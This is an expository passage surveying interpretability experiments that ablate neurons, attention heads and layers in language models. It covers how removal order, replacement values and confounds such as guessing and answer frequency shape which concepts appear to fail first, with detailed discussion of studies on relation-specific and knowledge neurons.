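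Engineers who shrink models use greedy ranking in the opposite direction, removing whatever does least harm. When *Hopscotch* (2025) removed nine attention blocks, the average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.2765 with a single ranking and 0.2247 with a greedy one. But *Prune&Comp* (2025) points out that each removal damages the model used to assess the remaining layers. Late in a greedy ranking, a unit's score may therefore reflect how much it matters to a damaged model.

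A greedy ranking also chooses removals using a single score, so the concept that supplies that score fails early. An alternative is to run a separate greedy ranking for each concept and compare how many removals it takes to destroy each one. This estimates the smallest set of units whose removal destroys the concept, which differs from how long the concept lasts under random removal. A and B both take two removals by this measure, even though A lasts nearly two removals longer on average in random order.

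### Which end of the ranking goes first

An early experiment shows how much it matters whether the highest- or lowest-ranked neurons are removed first. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied translation models built from recurrent networks, which came before transformers. They trained three models for each language pair on different data and ranked each neuron by how closely its activity matched that of some neuron in another model, assuming that important neurons would appear in every model. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points.

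Dalvi and colleagues also ranked the same neurons by how much their activity varied and by how far it strayed from its mean. Removing neurons in these orders did less damage, and fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons were the same as in the first ranking.

Reversing the direction can even change which of two networks looks more robust. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. These networks memorise their training examples first and get new sums right only much later, a delay known as grokking. The researchers changed how training divided the learning signal among neurons, and so produced two kinds of network that do the sums by the same method. In the concentrated kind, the outgoing weights of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer are as unequal as if only 154 neurons were in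 use, and about 84 neurons do almost nothing. In the distributed kind, the weights are spread as if 254 neurons were in use.

They measured deletion tolerance as the area under the accuracy curve,

tolerance = (1/0.8) ∫ a(p) dp, for p from 0 to 0.8,

where a(p) is the accuracy on new sums after deleting a fraction p of the neurons. A network that stayed perfect throughout would score 1. For some removal orders they reported instead how many neurons they could delete before accuracy fell below a threshold.

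| Removal order | Measure | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Deletion tolerance | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights first | Deletion tolerance | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Greedy, most harmful first | Neurons deleted before accuracy falls below 0.5 | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Share deleted with accuracy still at least 0.9 | 62% | 20% |
| Greedy, least harmful first | Neurons deleted with accuracy still at least 0.9 | 191 | 160 |

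The distributed network is more robust than the concentrated one in the first three rows and less robust in the last two. The concentrated network can lose 62% of its neurons only because the deletion starts with those it hardly uses. The same reversal could occur between concepts in a language model if one depended on a few strong neurons and another on many weak ones, but Sager and colleagues compared separate networks and didn't test this.

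Even in a single network, the number of neurons a concept appears to need can change tenfold with the order of deletion. When Sager and colleagues deleted the smallest weights first from a wider version of the distributed network, with 2,048 neurons, it needed 1,692 of them to keep 95% accuracy. When they chose the deletions greedily, it needed only 171.

### What a ranking measures

Many rankings use a shortcut instead of measuring a unit's effect on the concept. A popular one for layers treats a layer as unimportant if its input and output point in nearly the same direction. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) compared this shortcut with the accuracy that three models lost when each layer was removed. The shortcut rates layer 16 of the open model OLMo as almost unimportant, but removing it cut accuracy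 by 66% on average over ten datasets, because later layers amplify its small changes. The effects also differed between tasks. Removing one block of Mistral raised accuracy on a maths dataset by about 25% and lowered it on a coding dataset by about 6%.

For neurons, a common shortcut is to train a probe for a property such as tense and rank the neurons by how much the probe relies on them. Researchers usually judge the ranking by how well the same probe does with only the top neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) shows that a strong probe can do well on this test even when its ranking is bad. In about half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe given random or bottom-ranked neurons beat another probe given its own top-ranked ones.

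The model also may not use the information that the probe finds. In most of their tests on multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons that represent each word in layer 2 without adding errors. In some cases, the reversed ranking worked better than the original.

Zeroing itself may have been part of the problem. Pushing 50 neurons towards the values typical of the other grammatical gender in Spanish produced errors in 49% of the model's predictions, and 37% of predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking produced errors in 1%. A model can therefore still express a concept after some of the neurons it uses to express it are zeroed.

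Measuring the effect on the model's output doesn't require a probe, but the experimenter still has to choose which part of the output to measure. Mishra ranked attention heads by how much less probable chosen tokens became when each head's output was replaced with its average. When a model writes out its reasoning, measuring only the final answer makes almost every head appear unimportant, because the reasoning usually states the answer already and the model can copy it. Mishra ranked heads by their effect on the answer and by their effect on the reasoning, then used each ranking to remove the least important heads from two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. With the same number of heads removed, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower when the ranking was based on the answer.

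Single neurons may have effects too small to rank, so a removal order built from their scores could be close to random without the experimenter knowing it. In one of Mishra's models, the median effect of ablating a neuron was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding error can produce. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06, which is close to chance, and the correlation reached 0.78 only when Mishra ablated neurons in groups of about 100. Adding up the individual effects didn't help, because in 90% of the groups their sum had the opposite sign from the effect of ablating the whole group.

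Repeated rankings must agree before we can trust one, but they can agree and still be wrong. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of ranking "neuron rows", the sets of weights that each produce one number in an attention or feed-forward layer. They zeroed the lowest-ranked rows and, in separate tests, the highest-ranked ones, then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, ranking rows by their average activation gave nearly the same order from 8 texts as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% raised perplexity to about 140,000, which is worse than giving each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary the same probability. Integrated gradients, a method that estimates each row's effect on the output, was less stable,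 with a correlation of 0.965, but zeroing its lowest-ranked 30% gave a perplexity of only 98.

Eswar and colleagues summarise each ranking by subtracting the perplexity after removing the bottom rows from the perplexity after removing the top rows. They argue that this cancels any general effect of zeroing so many rows. That is reasonable when the damage is mild, but at 30% removal the gap mostly reflects how badly the model breaks without the top rows. The gaps for the two rankings above differ by less than a factor of two, while the damage from removing their bottom rows differs by a factor of about 1,400.

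Their layer-matched control is more useful because it separates the choice of layers from the choice of rows within them, which a random control that ignores layers can't do. It removes random rows, but takes the same number from each layer as the ranking does. For integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301 with the control and 98 with the ranking, so the choice of rows within layers mattered. For layer-wise relevance propagation, another way of tracing the output back to its sources, perplexity was 459 with the control and 830 with the ranking. This second ranking found harmless rows by picking the right layers, and random rows in those layers did even better.

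### Zero or average

The value used to replace a unit's output can determine which units seem to matter. A head's output on a text x is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the part that depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. If later layers rely on the constant μ, zeroing the head can damage the model even when the head carries no useful information about the text.

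One experimenter nearly reported such damage as a discovery while studying Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12, picked out a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word, and looked for the attention head that drives it. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by more than half, far more than zeroing any other head did. The effect vanished when the experimenter used mean ablation instead.

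| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

The two methods sometimes agree. Ablating head 6 by either method reduced a different feature, for repeated phrasing, by about 30%.

The same experiment shows why a whole curve is worth more than one point on it. The intact model correctly copied a word from earlier in the text about 58% of the time. Removing the 5, 10, 25 and 50 features most associated with copying lowered this by 2.6, 4.7, 8.9 and 10.1 points, while 50 random features cost less than 1 point. The last figure alone might suggest that the experimenter had found where copying is stored. The curve flattens out with most of the ability intact. After retraining the autoencoder from two other random starting points, removing the top 50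 features cost 18.8 and 12.2 points, and the individual features did not match between runs. (Autoencoders bring further measurement problems of their own.)

Zero and mean ablation should agree when a unit's average activation is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement* compared the damage from the two methods across grammatical tests. The correlation was 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are tiny, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero. An average output far from zero would explain the result for head 3. The two methods also often agree on units with large effects. Zeroing the five maths heads in *Compressed Sensing* lowered the GSM8K score by 41%, and replacing their outputs with averages lowered it by 36%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that GPT-2's first feed-forward layer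 ranked highest for factual recall under zeroing, averaging and swapping in values from another prompt.

Replacing neurons' values with resampled ones does much more damage than replacing them with constants. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced a random half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons, the individual numbers in its heads' outputs. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48% with zeros, 50% with averages and 51% with each neuron's most common value, but to between 18% and 27% with values taken from random or generated text. If an ability counts as lost when accuracy falls below half the intact level, removing half the neurons destroys next-token prediction under resampling but not under the other three methods.

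Survival counts from experiments with different replacement values are not comparable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran its main experiments with zeros, then repeated them with averages. This check takes little extra work, and an order of loss that appears with only one replacement value probably doesn't reflect how the model stores concepts.

### Confounds between concepts

Removing neurons and features in an order that favours no concept can still give a misleading result if some concepts have easier tests. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, correcting for guessing or comparing tasks in the same answer format. In nine of the rankings, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed.

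The simplest problem is that concepts start at different accuracies. A concept that starts at 60% is closer to a threshold of 50% than one that starts at 95%. Researchers usually control for this by dividing each score by its starting value. Sager and colleagues used a similar control when their distributed network started slightly less accurate than their concentrated one. They stopped pruning each network at two points below its own starting accuracy, and the distributed network still needed 146 neurons, compared with 82 for the concentrated one.

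Another control is to test only the questions that the intact model answers correctly, but some of those answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows 40% of the facts in a four-option test and guesses the rest, it will get about 55% right, and more than a quarter of its right answers will be lucky guesses. Those answers will seem to fail at the slightest damage. Asking about each fact several times removes most of the lucky guesses. In their test of capital cities, Wang and Bagci kept a country only if the intact model had answered every question about it correctly.

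Two concepts with the same accuracy may still differ in margin, which Wang and Bagci measured as the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. Task fragility was highly correlated across their models, with a median correlation of 0.946. Adjusting for starting accuracy barely changed this (0.921), but adjusting for the margin lowered it to 0.678. A wide margin helps a concept last longer, so a study that aims to predict what a damaged model will lose should not adjust for it. A study that aims to count backup copies should compare concepts with similar margins, because a concept could last longer due to a wide margin rather than more copies.

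The number of possible answers sets the score that guessing will earn. On yes-or-no questions a model that has lost the concept completely still gets about half right, so with a threshold of 50% the concept may never fail. The correction is

c = (a − κ)/(a₀ − κ),

where a is the accuracy after damage, a₀ the intact accuracy and κ the accuracy from guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues use one minus this quantity as their measure of a layer's relevance, setting scores below chance to zero. The correction can reverse a result. In one of the studies that Wang and Bagci rechecked, Mistral 7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on the multiple-choice test MMLU when it had to handle longer texts. As shares of the ability above guessing, the losses were 48% and 70%. The formula becomes unstable when a₀ is close to κ, so Wang and Bagci excluded tasks on which the intact model had less than 40% of the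 possible gain over guessing. For a four-option test, that means an accuracy below 55%.

Language models lose rare words more easily than common ones. Among the capitals that the intact models knew, those that appear more often with their country in a large body of training text survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42. Damaged models also drifted towards common answers. When they named the wrong capital, it was more common than the right one in 62% to 100% of cases. In a more extreme case, Antverg and Belinkov found that heavily damaged models predicted "and", "if" and finally punctuation. A damaged model can therefore seem to keep a concept just because its correct answers are common words. Researchers can control for this by matching concepts for the frequency of their answers, or by holding that frequency constant statistically. They should use the frequency of the answer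 rather than the subject. When Wang and Bagci held the country's frequency constant, the capital's frequency still predicted survival, but the country's frequency predicted little once they held the capital's constant.

Because of floor effects, an experiment can't show which of two concepts was lost first if both are at the guessing level after the first step. Wang and Bagci fitted their curves only to points where the model kept between 3% and 97% of its ability on a task. Mishra compared methods only on models whose curve included a point between 25% and 50% of the intact model's accuracy, a rule that revealed the overly wide steps.

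The last confound is a general loss of fluency. A model that can no longer write a sentence will fail every written test, even if it retains the knowledge being tested. One control is to score the content of an answer separately from its form. Wang and Bagci prompted models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors broke this format, and 79% of those still contained the right answer, which a strict test would have counted as lost knowledge.

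Another control is to track general language ability alongside the concepts and stop counting lost concepts once that ability collapses. Perplexity is the usual measure, but it can be misleading. In one of Mishra's larger models, removing the heads chosen by the answer-based ranking lowered accuracy by about 20 points more than removing those chosen by the reasoning-based one, yet the model predicted its own reasoning text slightly better. The 20-point estimate is uncertain.

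Grammar and content can also fail separately. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to a question about a rubber band aged by heat. When the researchers zeroed the neurons most important for language, the answer had grammatical errors but correct physics. When they instead zeroed those most important for physical reasoning, the answer was fluent but wrong. This is a single example, but it shows that fluency alone doesn't establish whether a concept has survived.

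### How certain an order is

A single run is not enough to rank concepts that fail close together. When Wang and Bagci applied the same random damage at the same strength twice, a task's accuracy typically differed by 0.117 between the runs. In the six-unit model, a single random order ranks A and B wrongly 20% of the time. Taking the majority of three random orders reduces this to about 10%, and the majority of five to about 6%. A 6% error rate is tolerable for one pair, but 16 tasks make 120 pairs, and some will probably come out in the wrong order.

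Researchers usually report how well the order repeats as a rank correlation. For m concepts without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a concept's ranks in two runs. A high value says little about neighbours in the ranking. If 16 concepts swap places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, ρ is still 0.976. A few extreme concepts can also hold the correlation up. Wang and Bagci dropped the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, and the agreement between kinds of damage fell from about 0.90 to 0.73. Shuffling the labels gave 0.18 or less 95% of the time, so the remaining order is real but less exact.

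Error bars should reflect the choice of units as well as the choice of questions. Mishra recalculated the head ranking from several samples of text and found that the choice of sample caused more variation than the test questions did, so the intervals come from resampling both. For one model with three samples, the estimated difference between two rankings was 20.5 points, with a 95% interval from −7.4 to 38.4. Resampling only the questions would have made the result look much more certain.

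Some concepts never fail before the experiment ends or the model collapses, so we know only that their survival counts are larger than the last number of units tested. Leaving these concepts out removes the most robust ones from the ranking, while using the last number tested as their count makes them look more fragile than they are. Medical researchers have standard methods for such "censored" data because some patients are still alive when a study ends. A simpler option is to report, for every pair of concepts, the share of random removal orders in which each failed first. A concept that never failed ranks after any that did, and a pair in which neither failed counts as undecided.

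## Experiments that switch off neurons tied to facts and relations

Facts suit ablation experiments because the answers are short and easy to check. They also have separable parts. For example, "The CEO of NVIDIA is Jensen Huang" links a subject (NVIDIA) to an object (Jensen Huang) by a relation (being the chief executive). In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether some neurons are tied to a relation itself, regardless of the subject. They set increasing numbers of neurons to zero for 12 relations, so their results come close to showing the order in which a model loses a list of concepts.

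### Finding the neurons for a relation

Liu and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, an open model released by Meta in 2023. They took facts from a public collection, keeping only relations with more than 300 facts: a company's chief executive and headquarters, a landmark's country and continent, a star's constellation, the company behind a product, and a person's father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport and playing position. They set aside 50 facts per relation for testing and used the rest to find neurons, leaving out any that the intact model got wrong. They prompted the models with short questions such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and counted an answer as right if its first two tokens matched those of the correct one.

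To rank the neurons for a relation, they ran its prompts along with four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a prompt and used average precision to measure how well that number separated the two groups. To compute average precision, they sorted the prompts from highest output to lowest. At each prompt about the relation, they took the share of prompts up to and including that one that were about the relation, and they averaged these shares to get the score. If only two prompts are about the relation and they rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. A neuron that separates the groups perfectly scores 1, and one with no connection to the relation scores about 0.2, because one prompt in five is about the relation.

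This ranking is based on when a neuron is active, not on its effect on the answer. A neuron that every relation needs would rank low and be removed late. This helps separate the relations, but it also means that a relation can look robust simply because the neurons it depends on ranked low.

Liu and colleagues also count more things as neurons than most researchers do. In Llama 2, the activation of a feed-forward neuron is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. They count both numbers separately, as well as each entry of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, which gives 835,584 neurons in the 7B model and 1,310,720 in the 13B model. When they drew the top 3,000 from the gates alone, the damage was similar to that in the main experiment, but drawing them from the other factor hardly affected most relations. Zeroing either factor makes the product zero, which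 switches off the same neuron in the usual sense, so the difference must come from which neurons each ranking picked. The gate seems to be a better guide than the other factor to what a neuron is for.

### Which relations failed first

Zeroing the top 3,000 neurons for a relation (0.36% of all neurons in the 7B model) clearly lowered accuracy on held-out facts for most relations. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference on average over ten draws. Accuracy fell to zero in only one case, the relation between a landmark and its country in the 13B model.

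Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons serve the relation and not particular entities, since the test facts had different subjects from the facts used in the ranking. But some answers must overlap, because more than 300 landmarks share at most seven continents. The test prompts also used the same templates as the ranking prompts, so some neurons might respond to a word such as "CEO". A test in other languages suggests that this is not the full explanation. When the questions were translated into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, switching off the neurons found in English lowered accuracy in nearly all of these languages too. The exceptions include the 13B model's landmark-country neurons, where switching them off wiped out accuracy on the relation in English but not in German.

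The researchers then varied how many of each relation's top neurons they zeroed, from 10 to 50,000. In the 7B model, zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on instruments by a similar amount. For most other relations, accuracy dropped substantially only when they zeroed 3,000 or 10,000 neurons. Accuracy on occupation was still about 20% after they zeroed 50,000 neurons, which is 6% of the neurons counted.

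The constellation score fell by 15 out of 50, which is too much to put down to chance. Smaller differences between relations are less reliable, because a score near 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. The number of neurons switched off also rises in large steps, so a relation that first fails at 3,000 might have started failing anywhere above 1,000. The results support a rough grouping into fragile, ordinary and robust relations, but not a ranking of all 12.

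Even the rank of the constellation relation depends on the threshold. In a follow-up test, the model still answered at least 14 of the 50 questions after losing 1,000 neurons. So it lost 15 answers when the first 50 neurons were removed and at most 11 more when the next 950 were. Constellations are among the first relations to suffer, but a low enough threshold would give them a survival count above 1,000.

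Liu and colleagues speculate, without testing it, that relations with few distinct answers are fragile because fewer neurons may be critical to them. If the number of answers alone determined fragility, landmark continents should be the most fragile relation, but they don't list it as an example of a fragile relation. Lucky guesses might be raising its score, since a damaged model that names a random continent will sometimes be right. Guessing could also explain why accuracy on occupations holds up as neurons are removed, since a model that no longer knows a person's occupation can still score points by answering "actor" or "politician". In the 13B model, accuracy on occupations and product makers levelled off as more neurons were removed, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorised those facts well. Without a correction for guessing, the accuracy curves can't show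 whether memorisation or guessing is responsible.

Zeroing the top 50,000 neurons for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero. The model had probably lost some general ability to produce answers, so its failure on headquarters is weak evidence that these neurons are specific to that relation. Zeroing the top neurons for other relations seldom had this effect, even at 50,000.

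### Damage that builds up

If a model retains a fact after losing 1,000 neurons but not after losing 3,000, losing the extra 2,000 alone might be enough to remove the fact, or the model might have to lose neurons from both groups. To distinguish these cases, Liu and colleagues restored the first 1,000 neurons in the 7B model and switched off only the extra 2,000.

| Relation | Facts lost between 1,000 and 3,000 neurons | Of these, lost with only the extra 2,000 off |
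|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 11 | 2 |
| Company's headquarters | 5 | 0 |
| Landmark's continent | 6 | 2 |
| Landmark's country | 6 | 0 |
| Person's father | 6 | 2 |
| Person's mother | 7 | 5 |
| Person's occupation | 8 | 1 |
| Person's instrument | 3 | 0 |
| Person's sport | 8 | 0 |
| Person's playing position | 20 | 11 |
| Product's company | 9 | 2 |
| Star's constellation | 14 | 0 |
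| All | 103 | 25 |

For 78 of the 103 facts, the model could lose either group of neurons and still answer correctly, but not both. If a wrong answer counts as damage of 1, the interaction between the groups is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, the same as for a redundant pair. For the other 25, removing the extra 2,000 neurons alone caused a wrong answer, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Two relations, playing position and mother, account for 16 of those 25.

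Simple addition can make it look as if most facts have a backup copy. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and each of two groups of neurons contributes 2 logits to that lead. Removing either group leaves a lead of 1, and removing both puts the right answer 1 behind. The two effects on the logits just add up, but the groups look redundant because the answer is scored only as right or wrong. Liu and colleagues call the effect "cumulative", which fits both explanations. Recording the size of the lead after each removal would help to tell them apart.

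### Do common facts last longer?

Within one relation, some facts also survived more damage than others, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the model had stored common facts more robustly. They compared "resilient" facts, which the model got right before and after losing 3,000 neurons, with "sensitive" facts, which it got right only before the loss. Meta has not published Llama 2's training data, so to estimate how common each fact was, they counted the documents containing both its subject and its object in Dolma, an open collection of text with 3 trillion tokens.

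Resilient facts were more frequent on average in nine of the 12 relations in the 7B model. In the 13B model, no landmark-country facts survived, which left 11 relations to compare, and resilient facts were more frequent in nine of them. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for both the size and direction of each difference, gave p-values of 0.11 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 13B model.

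This evidence is only suggestive. A p-value of 0.11 means that a pattern at least this strong would turn up about one time in nine if frequency made no difference. The 13B result is significant at the usual 5% level, but a standard correction for running two tests would raise its p-value to 0.06. It also isn't independent confirmation, because the two models come from the same family and faced the same questions. The averages could also hide differences between facts, since a few very famous ones can dominate the mean for a relation.

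Another problem is how Liu and colleagues express the difference. They subtract the average frequency of resilient facts from that of sensitive facts, then divide by the latter. If resilient facts are ten times as common, the result is −9, but if sensitive facts are ten times as common, it is only +0.9. A signed-rank test on these ratios would therefore give more weight to relations that support the hypothesis. If they ran the test on the raw frequencies instead, it would avoid this bias but give more weight to relations about famous subjects.

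If common facts do last longer, the model may store more copies of them, or the right answer may start with a wider margin over the alternatives. The model may also default to common answers, since the answer's frequency mattered more than the subject's in Wang and Bagci's test of capital cities. Counting documents that mention the subject and object together can't show whether the model has stored the pair well or is defaulting to a familiar name.

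### Shared neurons and removals that help

Some relations share many of their neurons. Two random sets of 3,000 neurons in the 7B model would share about 11 (3,000² / 835,584). The sets for occupation and playing position share 297, and those for father and mother share 2,053. The overlap between father and mother is partly an artefact, because the questions for both are largely about the same celebrities.

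Relations that shared neurons did not reliably fail together, but switching off one relation's neurons sometimes damaged another. In both models, switching off the neurons for a person's sport seriously harmed facts about playing positions, while switching off the position neurons did much less harm to facts about sports. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to determine the sport before it can determine the position. Such a one-way dependence would make a specific concept fail before a general one. But playing position may simply be easier to break. It lost 20 of its 50 answers as the number of its own neurons switched off rose from 1,000 to 3,000, more than any other relation, so it might have suffered badly from almost any related damage.

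Removing the constellation neurons also harmed facts about the continents of landmarks in both models, a looser link that possibly arises because both relations involve location. In the 13B model, several relations about location shared many neurons, and removing the neurons for landmark countries damaged the whole group. The 7B model showed no such pattern, despite having the same training data. Wang and Bagci found that the fragility of tasks was very similar across models when the damage was random. The order in which concepts fail under targeted removal seems less consistent across models, perhaps because each model distributes functions across its neurons differently.

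Some removals improved accuracy. The 7B model got better at naming people's mothers after losing the neurons for any of five other relations. Removing the landmark-country neurons improved the 7B model's accuracy on continents but lowered the 13B model's. Liu and colleagues call this interference, and suggest that neurons for one relation can confuse the model about another. With 50 test facts, one extra right answer raises accuracy by two percentage points, so some of the smaller improvements may be luck.

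### Neurons for kinds of things

In an appendix to the same study, Liu and colleagues repeated the search for 11 kinds of subject that are closer to concepts in the everyday sense, such as people, companies, stars, superheroes and Pokémon. To exclude relations, they used open phrases such as "Lincoln has a", which a model can complete only by using its stored information about Lincoln. Most of the neurons they found were tied to a concept or a relation, but not both. Some were tied to both where one might expect it, for example to the concept of a company and the relation between a company and its chief executive.

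They then zeroed the top 3,000 neurons for each concept and asked 100 factual questions about it. Accuracy fell steeply for Pokémon, superheroes and stars. In the 13B model, it held steady for people and rose for presidents.

Narrow concepts seem to be lost earlier than the broad concept "person", but this is hard to judge because the concepts were tested with different kinds of questions. Those about people covered fathers, instruments, universities and other topics, so neurons for "person" in general might not matter to any one of them. All the questions about presidents asked for dates, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons they removed held other knowledge about presidents that was interfering. The constellation of a star was already one of the most fragile relations. The experiment stopped at 3,000 neurons, and Liu and colleagues expect that removing more would eventually damage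 the broader concepts as well. A fair comparison would ask the same kinds of questions about a broad concept and a narrow one within it, such as people and presidents.

### Facts with more than one set of neurons

Dai and colleagues introduced the name "knowledge neurons" in 2022 for neurons that contribute strongly to a particular fact. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for facts that a model holds in more than one place. They studied multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, two early kinds of transformer, using fill-in-the-blank questions such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___".

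Suppose five knowledge neurons are linked to a fact. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 does no noticeable harm, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five makes the right answer much less likely. Chen, Cao and colleagues call such neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different parts that can do the same work, because the two sets can substitute for each other. They avoid "redundant" because each set may also hold other facts, which the model could lose if that set were deleted.

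Formally, a group of neurons is degenerate for a fact if it meets two conditions:

- suppressing any part of the group, short of the whole, lowers the probability of the right answer by at most T_low;
- suppressing the whole group lowers it by more than T_high.

Testing every subset is impractical, since ten neurons have 1,023 non-empty subsets but only 45 pairs, so the researchers searched only for pairs. They suppressed each knowledge neuron by itself, kept those whose suppression did little harm, and then suppressed these two at a time.

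The search misses any fact with three independent copies, because suppressing two of them does no damage. It finds the example with neurons 1 to 5 only if each set fails when it loses one neuron. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), by several of the same researchers, replaced the pair search with a clustering method that allows groups of any size.

The interaction between two neurons in a degenerate pair is greater than T_high − 2T_low, so it is guaranteed to be positive only when T_high is at least twice T_low. If the thresholds are closer together, two neurons that each make a small, separate contribution could be mistaken for backups.

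There is a deeper difficulty in how the search begins. It considers only neurons that already count as knowledge neurons, which Chen, Cao and colleagues identify with a version of integrated gradients. They move a neuron's value w from a baseline w₀ to its actual value w₁ and add up the effect on F, the probability of the right answer:

(w₁ − w₀) ∫ F′(w₀ + α(w₁ − w₀)) dα, for α from 0 to 1.

If only one neuron changes, as in their definition, this integral is exactly F(w₁) − F(w₀), the damage from resetting that neuron alone to its baseline. Like any single ablation, it gives a dormant backup a score of zero, so the backup never enters the search. The method can find pairs of neurons that share a fact if both are at least partly active, but it will tend to undercount the copies of a fact.

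### Are these neurons about knowledge?

Niu, Liu, Zhu and Penn challenged the whole approach in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They applied the same methods to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and could locate and edit neurons for it much as others had for facts. They also tested whether edited models could state a new fact the other way round and accept synonyms, as a model that had learned the fact should, but the models often failed. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward weights store patterns that help produce particular words, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

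*Knowledge Localization* (2024), by some of the researchers who had worked on degenerate neurons, reported that for many facts, different wordings of the same question led to different neurons. It proposed that the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact, and that attention helps select which neurons the model uses.

Both papers bear on what a loss order measures. If each wording has its own neurons, an experiment that tests only one wording may record a loss when the model can still state the fact in another. How robust a fact appears would then depend on how many routes lead to it from the tested question. The translated questions in Liu and colleagues' study partly guard against this. The damage usually carried over to other languages, which shows that the neurons respond to more than English wording. But a translated question still asks for the fact in the same direction.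 Asking which company Jensen Huang runs would be a harder test because it reverses that direction.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons as units

These experiments all assume that it makes sense to remove individual neurons. For several years, most interpretability researchers disagreed. The Transformer Circuits Thread argued in 2023 that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers at Anthropic still held this view in August 2026, when *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) described each neuron's activation as contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context.

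Cammarata disputes how common this is. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. It is still far higher than in 2023, when an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons.

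Cammarata explains the remaining mixtures by how neurons develop in training, when they often spread from one pattern to a neighbouring one. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". How broad a concept a neuron covers can also depend on the network's size. In the image models that Cammarata trained, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have several neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, removing a neuron should mostly damage related concepts together. Closely related concepts would then fail at the same step in a small model and separately in a large one.

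Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. By that measure, a neuron mixed unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their leading example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These facts share only their answer, but removing the neuron should weaken both. This may be why the number of distinct answers matters, as Liu and colleagues suspected. If many facts share an answer, they may also share the neurons that produce it.

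Although a single fact usually involves many neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This makes Liu and colleagues' results seem less odd. The thousands of neurons switched off to remove one relation may represent related concepts rather than unreadable fragments of the relation.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses at a time. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When the researchers kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts for each token and zeroed the rest, the model's average loss rose by 2.9%.

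This does not mean that the model could permanently do without 92.2% of those neurons. Neurons that are weak on one token may be strong on the next, and Tigges and colleagues chose the weak ones afresh each time. A neuron that is inactive in nearly all text could also be crucial to a rare fact. The result mainly suggests that a given neuron will matter in few texts, which should make concepts easier to remove separately in an experiment that switches off the same neurons throughout.

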